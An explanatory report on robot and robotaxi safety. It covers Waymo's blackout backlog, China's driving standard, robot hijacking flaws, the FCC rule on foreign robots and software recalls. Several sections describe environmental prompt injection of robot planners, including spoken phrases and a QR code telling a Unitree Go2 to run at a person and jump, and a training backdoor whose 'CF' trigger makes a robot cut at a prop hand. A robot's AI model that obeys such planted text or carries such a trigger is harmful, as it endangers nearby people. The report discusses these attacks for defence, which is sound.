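Waymo's cars had blocked streets three months earlier, even though the company could still communicate with them. On Saturday 20 December, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo had between 800 and 1,000 robotaxis in San Francisco, according to Gioino.

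Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but a car may also request confirmation from a remote employee that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that the requests for confirmation came in a spike. A backlog built up, answers came late, and waiting cars added to the congestion. Fortune describes cars that stopped in the middle of intersections, and a resident who counted five of them at one dark traffic light.

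Waymo paused the service on Saturday evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon. It told the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. Waymo said most passengers had finished their trips by then.

Koopman, quoted in Fortune, called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars, because Waymo couldn't help so many of them at once. He said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars began to have trouble, and asked what would have happened in an earthquake. The criticism seems fair, because a city-wide power cut is foreseeable in California and a company can count its own unanswered requests, though Waymo says the outage was exceptionally large. Waymo has not said how many requests it received or how long the cars waited, so outsiders can't judge how early the warning signs appeared.

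Shortly after the event, Smith considered three explanations: the wireless network might have failed, the cars might have rejected all advice, or Waymo might have managed the queue of requests badly. Waymo's later account best fits the third. Waymo could direct the cars to park, so a complete loss of communication is unlikely. Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff may have to free one particular car first, so answering requests in the order they arrive can leave all the cars stuck.

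Waymo began sending its fleet information about regional power cuts so that cars can cross dark intersections "more decisively". It also said it would improve its emergency procedures with the city and update its training for police and firefighters, more than 25,000 of whom had already taken it. The power-cut information matters most because it reduces the number of requests. It also removes some human checks, so its safety depends on whether those checks were catching mistakes. Waymo says it introduced the checks out of caution during its early deployment and is now adapting them to the size of its fleet.

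Emergency responders have other work to do during a blackout. At a hearing on 2 March, Mary Ellen Carroll, the head of San Francisco's emergency department, complained that responders were having to move the cars themselves and were becoming "a default roadside assistance".

### How a queue of requests grows

Remote assistance can fall behind quickly. If 30 agents each answer one request a minute and a blackout raises requests to 50 a minute, the queue grows by 20 requests a minute. The wait for a new request, in minutes, is the length of the queue divided by 30. These numbers are illustrative and don't describe Waymo's staff.

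| Minutes since the blackout began | Requests waiting | Wait for the newest request |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60 | 2 minutes |
| 10 | 200 | 6 minutes 40 seconds |
| 30 | 600 | 20 minutes |

After half an hour, the agents have answered three fifths of the requests, but 600 are still waiting and the newest will wait 20 minutes. If the surge then ends and requests fall to 10 a minute, the agents need another 30 minutes to clear the backlog.

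Small changes in the work can have a large effect on the queue. If each request takes 90 seconds instead of 60, perhaps because the intersections are crowded, the agents clear only 20 a minute. After half an hour, 900 requests are waiting, and the newest will wait 45 minutes. If requests take 60 seconds and the cars can decide two fifths of the cases alone, only 30 requests arrive each minute and no queue forms. Waymo's software change works this way.

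The simple calculation overstates the queue for a limited fleet, because a car that is already waiting doesn't send another request. Suppose 1,000 cars send 50 requests a minute when all of them are moving, and the agents can answer 30. The queue levels off at 400 cars, because the 600 still moving send only 30 requests a minute. Each waiting car still stands in the street for about 13 minutes, and cars stuck behind it may need help too.

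An operator can use the same arithmetic to decide when to act. If the operator in the table had followed a rule to stop accepting new trips once the wait exceeded two minutes, it would have reacted after three minutes. The cars also need their own time limit. After waiting 30 seconds for confirmation, a car could treat the intersection as an ordinary four-way stop and proceed if its sensors show that the way is clear, or turn off the road and park if they don't.

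A robot can have all its driving software on board and still depend on a remote service. In San Francisco, the cars waited for answers from people even though the link worked. In Wuhan, if the press accounts are right, losing the link alone stopped the cars. To reveal both problems, an inventory of models and computers also needs to list every answer the robot waits for, who gives it, and what the robot does when none comes.

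The French transport ministry's *Automated road transport safety demonstration* (DGITM, 2024) treats remote intervention as one of the functions that contribute to a system's safe operation. A maker therefore has to analyse how remote intervention can fail, including through a shortage of staff. Smith, in work with Matt Wansley, has called for emergency planning that includes local officials and covers lost communications, overwhelmed assistants and overwhelmed recovery crews.

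### China's mandatory safety standard

Since the Wuhan outage, China has issued a directly relevant standard, GB 44721-2026, *Intelligent and connected vehicle: Safety requirements for automated driving system*. It is the country's first mandatory national standard for Level 3 and Level 4 driving systems. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), a reference list of Chinese rules, it was issued on 30 July 2026 and takes effect on 1 July 2027, replacing a voluntary standard from 2024. It covers passenger and goods vehicles but doesn't apply to automated parking, humanoids or warehouse robots. TechNode reports that China has published the final text. The official record is on the public platform of the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration.

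The approval draft, completed on 16 June, contained a rule for failed connections. According to 凤凰网科技, when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, the driving system must carry out a reasonable control strategy itself, using the vehicle's own computers, and may not leave the problem to remote staff. TechNode confirms that the final standard covers remote assistance, but the rule may have changed before publication, so the issued text is the source for the exact requirement.

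A maker might argue that stopping in the lane is "reasonable", but another requirement makes that harder to defend. According to 北京青年报's *自动驾驶系统研发验证过程中须开展道路试验* (2026), which summarises the industry ministry's explanation, a system must be at least as safe as a qualified and attentive human driver. Such a driver wouldn't stop on an elevated road because a phone had lost its signal. The standard also specifies when a system must begin its minimal risk strategy and how to carry it out.

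The authorities check compliance in three ways. They examine the manufacturer's ability to manage safety, they review a safety file for the product, and an outside laboratory tests the vehicle on a track, on roads and in simulation. *自动驾驶“强标”获批！跑一亿公里也不算数？* (潘, 2026) describes the safety file's fixed logic as claim, argument and evidence. For a lost connection, the claim might be that the car leaves the traffic lane without remote help whenever it can do so safely. The argument would list the ways the link can fail, and the evidence would come from tests that cut the link on bridges, in tunnels and at dark intersections.

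潘 reports that a company must also update the file when it puts more cars on the road, enters a new area or changes the software. This could address the problem seen in San Francisco, where a procedure from Waymo's early deployment no longer suited a larger fleet, but only if inspectors counted remote staff as part of the system and asked for evidence of how many requests those staff can handle at once.

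Some places already have tests of this kind. A draft Beijing standard for track tests, 北京市市场监督管理局's *智能网联汽车封闭试验场地测试技术规范*, lists a test of communication between car and cloud separately from its tests of minimal risk strategies. An inspector interested in an outage like Wuhan's would combine them by cutting the link while the car is moving and recording where it stops.

Under the June draft, new models must comply from the start date, but models that already have approval get another 13 months, according to SESEC's *China Unveils Mandatory ADS Safety Standards, Aligning with UN Global Tech Regulation* (2026). If the final version keeps that schedule, some cars could go without the new safeguards until the summer of 2028.

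Local rules for test and demonstration fleets can fill part of the gap. Shanghai's rules, in force since 30 October 2026, require a driverless car that can't continue to perform a minimal risk response and its operator to send staff within 15 minutes. They also call for one remote safety officer per car, or one for every three cars with special approval, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*. That staffing would have shortened a queue like San Francisco's. It would help much less in an outage like Wuhan's, because remote officers can't help a car they can't connect to, and if a hundred cars stopped together, staff would have to visit each one.

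## Protecting a robot from hijacking

The connections that let remote staff help a stranded car could also let an intruder take control of it. The intruder may not need to know anything about the car's AI models. In 2026, security researchers disclosed ways to take over robot vacuums, a humanoid and a four-legged patrol robot. Most of the weaknesses were ordinary, such as a permission that was too broad, a missing ownership check and a control page without a login.

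### The ways in

| Way in | Machines one breach can reach | What the place of inference changes |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud account and command service | One owner's robots, if the intruder has that owner's password; a whole fleet, if the service itself has a permission flaw | Little: a robot with all its models on board still obeys the service |
| Local radio link | Robots within range, or all those on one site's network | With an edge server, the link also carries action chunks, so tampering with it can change movements directly |
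| Update channel | One robot, if the intruder deceives it locally; every robot that accepts the update, if the intruder controls the maker's server | With on-device inference, a bad model has to reach each robot; on a server, one replacement affects all of them at their next request |
| The model's inputs and training | Robots that see or hear a planted instruction; every robot that runs a model with a planted fault | Little, but it decides who can detect the attack |
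| Physical access | One robot, or many if it holds keys that work elsewhere | On-device inference puts the model's weights within a thief's reach; an edge server puts a whole site's models in one room |

Moving inference off the robot gives attackers another target. In the largest test by Adamopoulos and colleagues, someone who took over the server could have sent movements to 64 robots. The link to the server also needs protection, so a robot should check that each action chunk comes from the right server and hasn't been altered. A common method adds a 16-byte code to every message, which takes little extra bandwidth because it is only about 1% of the size of a 1.4-kilobyte action chunk.

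The reach of an attack through a robot's update channel depends on where the breach happens. CISA's *ECOVACS DEEBOT Vacuum and Base Station (Update A)*, a US government advisory, warns that flaws in several series of robot vacuums could let an attacker send them malicious updates. One flaw is a predictable key for the Wi-Fi connection between the vacuum and its base station. An attacker would have to be within range of that Wi-Fi to exploit it, which limits the damage to one home at a time. An attacker who controlled the maker's update server could reach many homes at once. Installing only software that carries the maker's digital signature can protect a robot against both attacks, as long as the maker keeps its signing key secret.

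Attackers can exploit most published security flaws without touching the machine. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) describes a database of flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them, launched on 2 December by the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference. Of the 1,134 flaws the group assessed, an attacker could exploit 897 over a network or from nearby, and only eight required contact with the hardware. The database has 255 records specific to robots, and an attacker could exploit 167 of those flaws over a network without a login or any action by the user. These figures cover only flaws that researchers looked for and published, so they don't show which ones criminals use, and they may overstate the share of remote flaws because researchers find those more attractive to look for.

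### Shark's cloud permissions

On 13 July 2026, according to CyberInsider, a researcher known as tokay0 published a flaw that let one Shark robot vacuum command others. Each vacuum identifies itself to a cloud service on Amazon Web Services (AWS) with a certificate, a digital proof of identity. Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026) compares the service to private inboxes, one for each vacuum. A certificate should give access only to its own vacuum's inbox, but SharkNinja, the maker, had set the permissions so broadly that one vacuum's certificate could be used to send commands to the inboxes of others in the same AWS region, a geographical cluster of data centres.

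Edwin Shuttleworth, a security tester quoted in *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026), called this "a classic authentication-versus-authorisation failure". Authentication checks who is making a request, and authorisation checks whether they are allowed to make it. Shark's service could recognise a genuine certificate but didn't check which vacuum it was allowed to command, so stronger passwords or better encryption wouldn't have helped.

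Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* reports that the researcher tokay0 had to take one vacuum apart to get its certificate, but could do everything after that remotely. tokay0 tested the method only on vacuums bought for the purpose. One was a different model, and the researcher viewed live video from its camera. The flaw also gave access to stored maps of the home and to the Wi-Fi password.

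To estimate the scale, tokay0 watched a single AWS region for 24 hours and counted the serial numbers of 1,517,605 Shark vacuums. Of those vacuums, 673,816 (44%) replied in a way that suggested they supported the command feature. The researcher did not try to take them over, so the figure is only an estimate of how many could be hijacked. It is more than 10,000 times the number of robots on the warehouse server.

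SharkNinja took 141 days to fix the flaw. According to Tom's Hardware, tokay0 reported it on 1 March, and the company acknowledged the report on 12 March and said on 27 April that it was under review. On 3 July, SharkNinja promised to provide a completion date by 10 July, but tokay0 says it never did. Rogerson dates the fix to 20 July, a week after publication. Publicity may have hurried the company, or the fix may have been nearly finished anyway. SharkNinja told Vacuum Wars, which covered the case in *Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher* (2026), that it had "completely addressed" the flaw. Vacuum Wars found no public evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers.

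A similar mistake had already exposed another maker's vacuums in February. Fortune (2026) reports that Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, used an AI coding assistant to work out how his new DJI Romo communicated with DJI's servers, so that he could steer it with a game controller. The servers accepted the security token for his own vacuum as proof that he owned nearly 7,000 of them in 24 countries. He could have watched through their cameras, listened through their microphones and mapped their owners' homes. Tom's Hardware puts the number at about 6,700 and says that DJI fixed the flaw within weeks and later paid a $30,000 reward. Azdoufal wasn't looking for a security flaw, and with AI assistants this capable, a maker can no longer protect its command service by relying on outsiders not to work out how it operates.

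### The Unitree G1 and its Bluetooth link

On 27 August 2026, the researcher Olivier Laflamme published two ways to take full control of the G1 EDU, a version of Unitree's humanoid for research and education. One works from the robot's own network and the other from within Bluetooth range. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the Bluetooth flaw as high severity and lists firmware up to version 1.5.2 as affected. An attacker using this flaw doesn't need a password or have to pair with the robot.

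The Bluetooth attack also depended on Unitree's cloud. A secret key protected the robot's settings, but the cloud service supplied that key to any logged-in Unitree user without checking that the user owned the robot. According to Laflamme, quoted in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026), an intruder could spy through the robot's camera and microphone, replace its onboard AI models, or disable collision detection on a machine that weighs about 90 pounds (41 kilograms).

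A compromised G1 could also attack another within Bluetooth range. Laflamme tested this with two robots in one room, so nobody knows how far the attack would spread in practice. If each compromised robot compromised another every five minutes, and all of them were within range of each other, all 64 humanoids in a warehouse would be compromised half an hour after the first. Researchers had already warned of this kind of spread in September 2025, when IEEE RAS reported an earlier Bluetooth flaw in two of Unitree's humanoids and two of its four-legged robots.

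Paganini reports that Unitree added the ownership check between 1 July and 6 August, about two months after Laflamme's report. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) explains that this blocked the demonstrated attack, but not an intruder who already had a robot's key. Stopping such an intruder requires new firmware on the robot itself. On 28 August, The Hacker News could not confirm which version contained a fix. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., Laflamme says that Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September and that it reportedly blocks the attack, but he has not checked this himself. Owners should therefore install this version and still keep the robot away from strangers' phones.

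### The Ghost Robotics Vision 60 and its local network

Armed forces and security teams use the Vision 60, a rugged four-legged robot. INCIBE's advisory *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (27 July 2026) lists three high-severity flaws in version 5.5.0 of the robot's mobile app.

- The robot's control page has no login. Anyone on its internal Wi-Fi can watch its cameras, steer it, manage its sensors and send commands, including the emergency stop.
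- A person with a modified app can join a session while the real operator is working. The operator stays connected and may notice nothing.
- The robot and the app don't verify each other's messages. An intruder on the network can cut off the operator, take over, and prevent the operator from regaining control.

All three require access to the local network, so one breach reaches only the robots on that network, far fewer than in the Shark case. This limit is less reassuring for a patrol robot than for a vacuum, because a patrol robot works near people who may want to disable it and may well get within radio range.

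The third flaw also undermines the operator's remote stop, because the stop command travels over the link the intruder has taken over. A hand-held transmitter on a separate radio channel would still work, as long as the maker protects that channel too.

INCIBE reported in July that no fix was available, and Modern Robotics & A.I. still found none on 4 December, 130 days after the advisory. Until there is a fix, the Wi-Fi password is the main barrier to hijacking. An operator can at least change it, limit who knows it and keep other devices off the network.

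### Why running the models on board doesn't isolate a robot

| | Shark vacuums | Unitree G1 EDU | Ghost Robotics Vision 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main flaw | Certificates worked for other vacuums | Cloud service didn't check ownership; weak Bluetooth software | No login; unverified messages |
| Where the intruder has to be | Anywhere, after opening one vacuum | Within Bluetooth range, or on the robot's network | On the robot's Wi-Fi |
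| What researchers tested | Vacuums tokay0 had bought | Two robots in one room | Not stated in the advisory |
| Possible reach | 673,816 vacuums responded in one region | Any affected robot nearby, then its neighbours | Robots on one local network |
| Made public | 13 July 2026 | 27 August 2026 | 27 July 2026 |
| Fix | In the cloud, 20 July | Ownership check by 6 August; firmware on 1 September, untested by Laflamme | None reported by 4 December |

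Laflamme took over the onboard computer that controls the G1's movements. An intruder who controls that computer can ignore the models' output or replace the models. The intruder can also switch off any checker for unsafe actions that the maker runs on it. So the limits on speed and force belong on a separate controller that accepts no changes over the network.

An onboard model can itself give attackers control of a robot. In a talk published by the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, researchers describe how a single spoken or written sentence to the language model on a Unitree humanoid led to full control of the robot. Although the model ran locally, a flaw in Unitree's cloud management service let them extend the attack to any Unitree robot connected to the internet.

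A maker could isolate a robot properly by leaving out the radio and the account. Tom's Hardware notes that the run of breaches has increased interest in vacuums that work offline. The owner of an offline vacuum would lose little more than the app. An offline humanoid that works near people would also lose its remote stop and fault reports, and someone would have to install each update in person. A compromise is to switch Bluetooth off after set-up, put the robot on its own Wi-Fi network, and let it contact the maker only to fetch updates and send reports.

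Central services also have a security advantage, because the company that runs one can see every command. A genuine Shark vacuum doesn't need to write to another vacuum's inbox, so a single such message would have been enough to raise an alarm. An owner at home could not have seen the message. The company can also fix a flaw in its cloud service for everyone at once, as SharkNinja did without owners having to do anything, whereas new firmware has to reach each robot.

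An operator can test for this kind of flaw by putting two of its own robots on separate accounts and checking that neither account can see or command the other's robot. The test costs little, and a buyer of 64 robots could make passing it a condition of purchase.

### Instructions planted in the robot's surroundings

An attacker can also influence what a robot sees and hears without changing its software. UC Santa Cruz (2026) describes research led by Alvaro Cardenas and Cihang Xie, which found that misleading text on signs, posters and other objects could hijack an autonomous system's decisions. A robot's AI may read such text as an instruction. The researchers call this environmental indirect prompt injection.

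The attack is possible because a model processes the operator's instruction and the camera's images together. Words on a sign enter the model as part of an image, and no fixed rule inside the model gives the operator's words priority over them. A planner is probably more vulnerable than a small VLA because its makers train it to read and reason about text.

In August, at Black Hat USA 2026, a team called BT6 demonstrated hijacking on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. Antipov (2026), in *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека*, reports that the team used only the robot's standard camera and microphone, with Google's planners ER 1.6 and ER 2. BT6 did not break into the controller, steal a password or change the firmware. In one test, phrases spoken near the robot became part of the planner's context, and the planner could then choose more aggressive behaviour.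 The team compared what the robot did before, during and after. In another test, a QR code contained an instruction to find a person in black shoes, run up and jump, and the robot's behaviour changed noticeably after it read the code.

A demonstration like this establishes that the attack can work but not how often. BT6 distinguishes three kinds of failure:

- An outside instruction makes the robot move in a way that conflicts with its task or its safety rules.
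- The attacker's context displaces the operator as the source of commands.
- The robot ignores, delays or reinterprets later commands because of what it took in earlier.

The last of these is another reason for a stop command to bypass the model.

Limits on the robot can prevent some of the harm no matter who gave the instruction. A checker that keeps the robot at least one metre from people would reject the final approach and the jump. But BT6 found that the Go2 has a command that turns off obstacle avoidance, and concluded that a combination of assigned roles could disable object detection. If the planner can call such a command, an attacker may be able to trigger it with planted text. The firmware also contains a skill named "attack_people()". The name alone doesn't show what the skill does, but a maker can reduce the risk by removing any skill the robot doesn't need.

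Where the planner runs affects who could detect the attack. With a cloud planner such as ER 2, Google could look for the same planted text in requests from many customers and block an answer before the robot moved. A warehouse that runs its own planner can do the same for its own robots, but it won't know that the sign has appeared elsewhere. With a planner on a home robot, perhaps only the robot has the images, and telemetry as infrequent as the G1's would alert the maker too late. A filter on the robot could respond faster, but the maker would have to keep updating it to catch new attacks.

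BT6 also found more conventional flaws in the Go2. Antipov lists a way to forge messages during wireless updates, several flaws that allow remote control of the robot through the local network, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, and possible access to the storage the robot uses for a factory reset. An owner who suspects an intrusion would naturally try a factory reset, but if an intruder has changed that storage, the reset may restore the intruder's software.

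### Backdoors planted during training

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone trains into a model to appear only in response to a particular trigger. Researchers at Binghamton University in New York built one for robot planners and called the method MuTRAP. *Hidden Trigger Words Can Make AI-Controlled Robots Misbehave, Researchers Warn* (Patel, 2026) describes their physical test. Given the normal instruction, a wheeled robot brought a prop apple to a cutting board and cut it with a knife. When the researchers added the letters "CF" to the end of the instruction, the compromised language model produced a different plan, and the robot made the cutting motion on a prop human hand.

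The researchers had planted the fault, so the result doesn't mean that two letters can make an ordinary robot dangerous. It does show why a robot can do well in ordinary tests and still be unsafe. A tester who knew that the trigger was two capital letters could try all 676 combinations, but nobody would know that beforehand. If the trigger were four words from a 10,000-word vocabulary, there would be 10 quadrillion possible sequences.

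Such a model could get into a robot through a third party. Adnan Siraj Rakin, one of the researchers, points out that many robotics companies don't train their own language models and may use one that an outside supplier has trained for kitchens or warehouses. He says an attacker wouldn't necessarily need direct access to the model, but would need to know its architecture and use. An intruder could also install a compromised model later, since Laflamme's attack on the G1 allowed someone to replace the models on board.

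Remote attestation can show that a robot loaded the exact model its maker released, if the maker includes the model's weights in the check. This can reveal that someone replaced the model, but if the released version contains a backdoor, the robot will pass the check and still be unsafe. A check at start-up also can't rule out that someone altered the software afterwards.

A backdoor works the same way wherever the model runs, but the operator's options for investigating it depend on who holds the weights. An operator that has downloaded the weights can examine the model, test it for as long as it likes and keep an unchanged copy for investigators. If the model runs in the cloud, the operator can only send inputs and study the outputs. The provider can examine the model and, once someone finds the backdoor, replace it for every customer, but until then every customer is exposed.

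The Binghamton team also built a defence called PROTEA, which uses a language model to review a plan one step at a time, taking into account what the earlier steps have done to the surroundings. Patel gives the example of a robot that puts someone's medicine in a cardboard box and later gets an instruction to throw the box away. Each step looks harmless by itself, so a checker that reviewed them separately would probably miss that the medicine would be thrown away too.

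Shiqi Zhang, another of the researchers, calls PROTEA "reasonably accurate" at telling harmful plans from benign ones. The university's announcement included no detection rate, so it is hard to compare PROTEA with LEASH, the image-based checker from Zhu and colleagues. Both use a second model to check what the first one proposes. That second model should come from a different source, because two copies of a compromised model could share the same backdoor. PROTEA reviews plans, so it would not detect a fault that makes the VLA carry out a harmless-looking step in a harmful way.

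An operator can run such a checker on any computer that receives the plan. In a hybrid arrangement, the plan crosses the network as text, and a checker on the robot or on a computer in the warehouse could review it before the action layer starts.

### The FCC's decision on foreign-made robots

On 28 July 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC, 2026) added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List, which names equipment that US authorities consider an unacceptable security risk. Most electronic devices need FCC authorisation before anyone can import or sell them in the United States, and equipment on the list can't get it. The decision therefore bars new foreign-produced models from the US market unless they qualify for an exemption.

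The FCC restricted new foreign robots based on a determination by US national security agencies. The agencies' main concerns were that dependence on foreign robots is a supply-chain risk and that hostile actors could use networked robots to spy on Americans or "remotely commandeer the robots". *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks* (Paganini, 2026) describes the restriction as preventive. The decision cites no confirmed campaign against robots in use, but relies partly on security research into exposed cameras, Bluetooth attacks and remote control.

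#### Which robots it covers

*FCC Bans New Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters*, a summary by the law firm Fenwick, lists the criteria for a robot to be covered by the ban. It must move on the ground, operate at a distance from a person, and weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms) including any docking station. It must also have a sensor, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits a second, and software that controls its navigation, data collection or remote commands. The software may run "either locally or remotely" and includes AI model weights, so a maker can't avoid the rule by moving inference to a data centre.

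Home humanoids and mobile warehouse robots fit this definition. Robotaxis don't, because the FCC excludes connected vehicles, which come under separate Department of Commerce rules. The FCC also excludes drones, certain medical devices and fixed industrial robots. A warehouse could therefore import a new model of fixed packing arm, but not a new model of mobile robot to bring it boxes.

According to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*, a robot counts as domestic rather than "foreign-produced" if its maker manufactures it in the United States and domestic components account for more than 65% of the cost, a threshold that rises to 75% in 2029. The law firm adds that commercially available off-the-shelf products are exempt from the component test. The maker's nationality doesn't matter, although China is widely understood to be the target.

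Owners can keep their robots, and shops can continue selling models that were already authorised. The decision doesn't affect purchases by the federal government. Makers of new foreign models can apply for Conditional Approval from the Department of War until 1 January 2028. They have to disclose their ownership and components and commit to a plan for production in the United States. A floor-cleaning robot made by Matic has already received a conditional exemption tied to such a plan, according to Vacuum Wars.

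#### Whether the country of production indicates security

The best argument for the rule is that the maker could deliberately misuse the robot. A buyer can inspect a robot and find nothing wrong, but the maker can change its software later. If a hostile government can pressure the maker, no test at the time of purchase removes that risk, but excluding the product does, at least for new models.

But the rule doesn't directly test who has that power. Fenwick notes that a robot designed by a non-US company but produced in the United States may fall outside the ban, while one that a US company builds in Canada or Japan falls under it. A foreign company could therefore control the updates and cloud account of a robot that counts as domestic. A rule based on who holds the signing keys and runs the command service would address the stated fear more directly. The review for Conditional Approval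 covers ownership and product risks, but only for robots that have failed the production test.

A supplier's country is an even weaker guide to accidental flaws. SharkNinja is a Massachusetts company, and its cloud permissions let anyone with one stolen certificate reach hundreds of thousands of vacuums. Ghost Robotics is based in Philadelphia, and its Vision 60 still had no reported fix after 130 days. Unitree, the Chinese company in the comparison, corrected its cloud service about two months after the report, sooner than SharkNinja did. Three cases are too few to rank countries, and a company may not build its robots where it is headquartered. But the cases do show that buyers still need security tests when the supplier is American.

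The rule could also hinder repairs. Morrison Foerster warns that even minor changes to an existing model may need an authorisation that the FCC can no longer give. To avoid blocking security fixes, the FCC has issued a waiver that permits software and firmware updates for already authorised robots until at least 1 January 2029. The waiver doesn't cover hardware, so a maker that adds a more secure chip to an existing foreign-made model might not be able to sell the improved version. Unless the FCC extends the waiver, a robot bought lawfully in 2026 could lose its security updates while still in use.

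## Patching a robot's software and models

A security update takes effect only once it is running, and how long that takes depends largely on where the faulty software is, as Shark's cloud fix and Unitree's new firmware showed. The same applies to fixes for AI models, but a corrected model may also behave differently in situations unrelated to the fault.

### How a fix reaches the robot

A provider fixes a cloud model by replacing it on its own servers, and every connected robot uses the new version from its next request. A fix for software on the robot takes more steps. The maker builds it for that robot's hardware and signs it. The robot then downloads it, waits until a restart is safe, installs it and reports which version it is running.

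| | Cloud | Edge server | On-device | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who installs the fix | The provider | Whoever runs the server | The maker, perhaps with the owner's consent | The provider and the maker |
| When it takes effect | At the next request | At the next request after installation | After each robot's next safe restart | When both halves match |
| Which robots miss it | None that are connected | Those at sites that postpone it | Those that are off, offline or no longer supported | Those that still have the old half |
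| How to undo it | The provider restores the old version | The operator restores its own copy | The robot restarts from a stored copy | Both halves go back together |

Downloading is rarely the slow part of an update. The weights of π0 take up about 5.4 gigabytes, which would take 14 minutes to download over a home connection of 50 megabits a second. A warehouse with a gigabit connection would need 46 minutes to download a separate copy for each of 64 robots, or 43 seconds to download a single copy to its server.

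Waiting for a safe moment to install the update usually takes longer. A restart interrupts the models and perhaps the balance software, so a humanoid should be sitting down with nothing in its grippers, and a robotaxi should be parked without a passenger. The robot should check these conditions itself and postpone the installation if any isn't met. In a warehouse that works around the clock, the operator has to take robots out of service in turn. If it can spare four of its 64 robots at a time and each needs half an hour, updating the whole fleet takes eight hours.

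In a hybrid, the two halves also have to match. If a new planner calls a skill by a name that the robot's software doesn't contain, the call fails and someone notices. A split VLA can fail less visibly. The server's half sends lists of numbers to the half on the robot, and after retraining those lists may have the same length but a different meaning. The robot would then move incorrectly without any error message. Each message should include a version number, and the robot should reject any message whose version doesn't match its own half. A provider can avoid gaps in service by running the new server version alongside the old one, updating the robots in groups, and shutting down the old version once no robot uses it.

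A robot maker may have to wait for a supplier too. The Hacker News' *Critical CODESYS Flaw Lets Hackers Take Over Industrial Controllers Without a Password* (2026) reports a flaw in CODESYS, a widely used software platform for industrial controllers, that affects 26 products. Fixes are available for 13. A maker that has built one of the other 13 into its machine can do little except restrict access to the controller until the supplier releases a fix.

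### Releasing a fix in stages

The same procedure works for a model and for ordinary software, wherever they run.

1. Reproduce the fault with the version that was running at the time, and keep the case as a permanent test.
2. Restrict what the robots do until the fix is ready, for example by keeping them out of one aisle.
3. Test the fix on every type of robot in use, with the same chip, gripper and number format, and repeat the older tests.
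4. Release it to a few machines that do different jobs.
5. Watch them for a period fixed beforehand, counting collisions, force-limit stops, rejected actions and requests for help. Decide in advance which numbers would end the trial.
6. Widen the release in steps.
7. Confirm the version on every machine, and list the ones that haven't reported.
8. Keep the previous version ready to reinstall.

The number of machines in each step determines which new faults the operator is likely to see. Suppose 64 warehouse robots work 16 hours a day, and an update introduces two faults. One appears on average once in 50 robot-hours, the other once in 1,000. The chance that a fault has appeared at least once is:

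chance = 1 − e^(−robot-hours ÷ average robot-hours between faults)

| Stage | Robot-hours so far | Frequent fault has appeared | Rare fault has appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 robots for 2 days | 128 | 92% | 12% |
| 16 robots for 3 more days | 896 | Almost 100% | 59% |
| All 64 for 3 more days | 3,968 | Almost 100% | 98% |

A small trial finds frequent faults while few robots are affected, but it would probably miss a rare one, so the operator needs to be able to restore the previous version even after the whole fleet has the update. A cloud provider can also release in stages, by sending 1% of requests to the new model. If it replaces the model for everyone at once, every customer's robots are exposed to any faults in the new one.

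### Waymo's recalls

In the United States, a manufacturer that corrects a safety defect in a vehicle must file a recall, even if the fix is a software update that needs no workshop visit. Waymo's recall filings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road-safety regulator, therefore show in some detail how it patches a large fleet.

In 2025 an ordinary software update caused some Waymo cars that had stopped for a school bus to drive on while its lights were still flashing. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars already had a feature to keep them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicts what other road users will do, which led it to wrongly calculate that some stopped cars were in the way. The first known case occurred on 22 September. Waymo decided on a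 fix on 30 October and installed it in stages from 5 to 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first known case.

A trial on a few cars would probably not have revealed the problem. Waymo knew of 12 citations for this behaviour between 25 September and 14 November. With 3,067 cars in service, that is roughly one citation per 13,000 car-days, so a trial of 100 cars would have taken about four months, on average, to produce one. The behaviour was more common than the citations suggest, since the September case brought none. Even so, a maker has to test rare situations like this deliberately, on a track or in simulation.

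Whether the fix worked is still in dispute. Austin's school district reported five more incidents in November 2025 after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). During a staged release, such an incident may involve a car that doesn't have the fix yet, so investigators need to know each car's software version. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry into the remedy on 9 November 2026 because most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing it, so missing updates can't explain those incidents. The school district's reports were valuable because the district had no part in making the fix.

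The construction-zone fault also returned. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six cases of it in Phoenix in April and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, after which Waymo restricted freeway driving. Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and resumed some freeway operations on 25 June, four days before the last car got the update. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them priority over other freeway hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. But Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that eight more cars drove into closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November.

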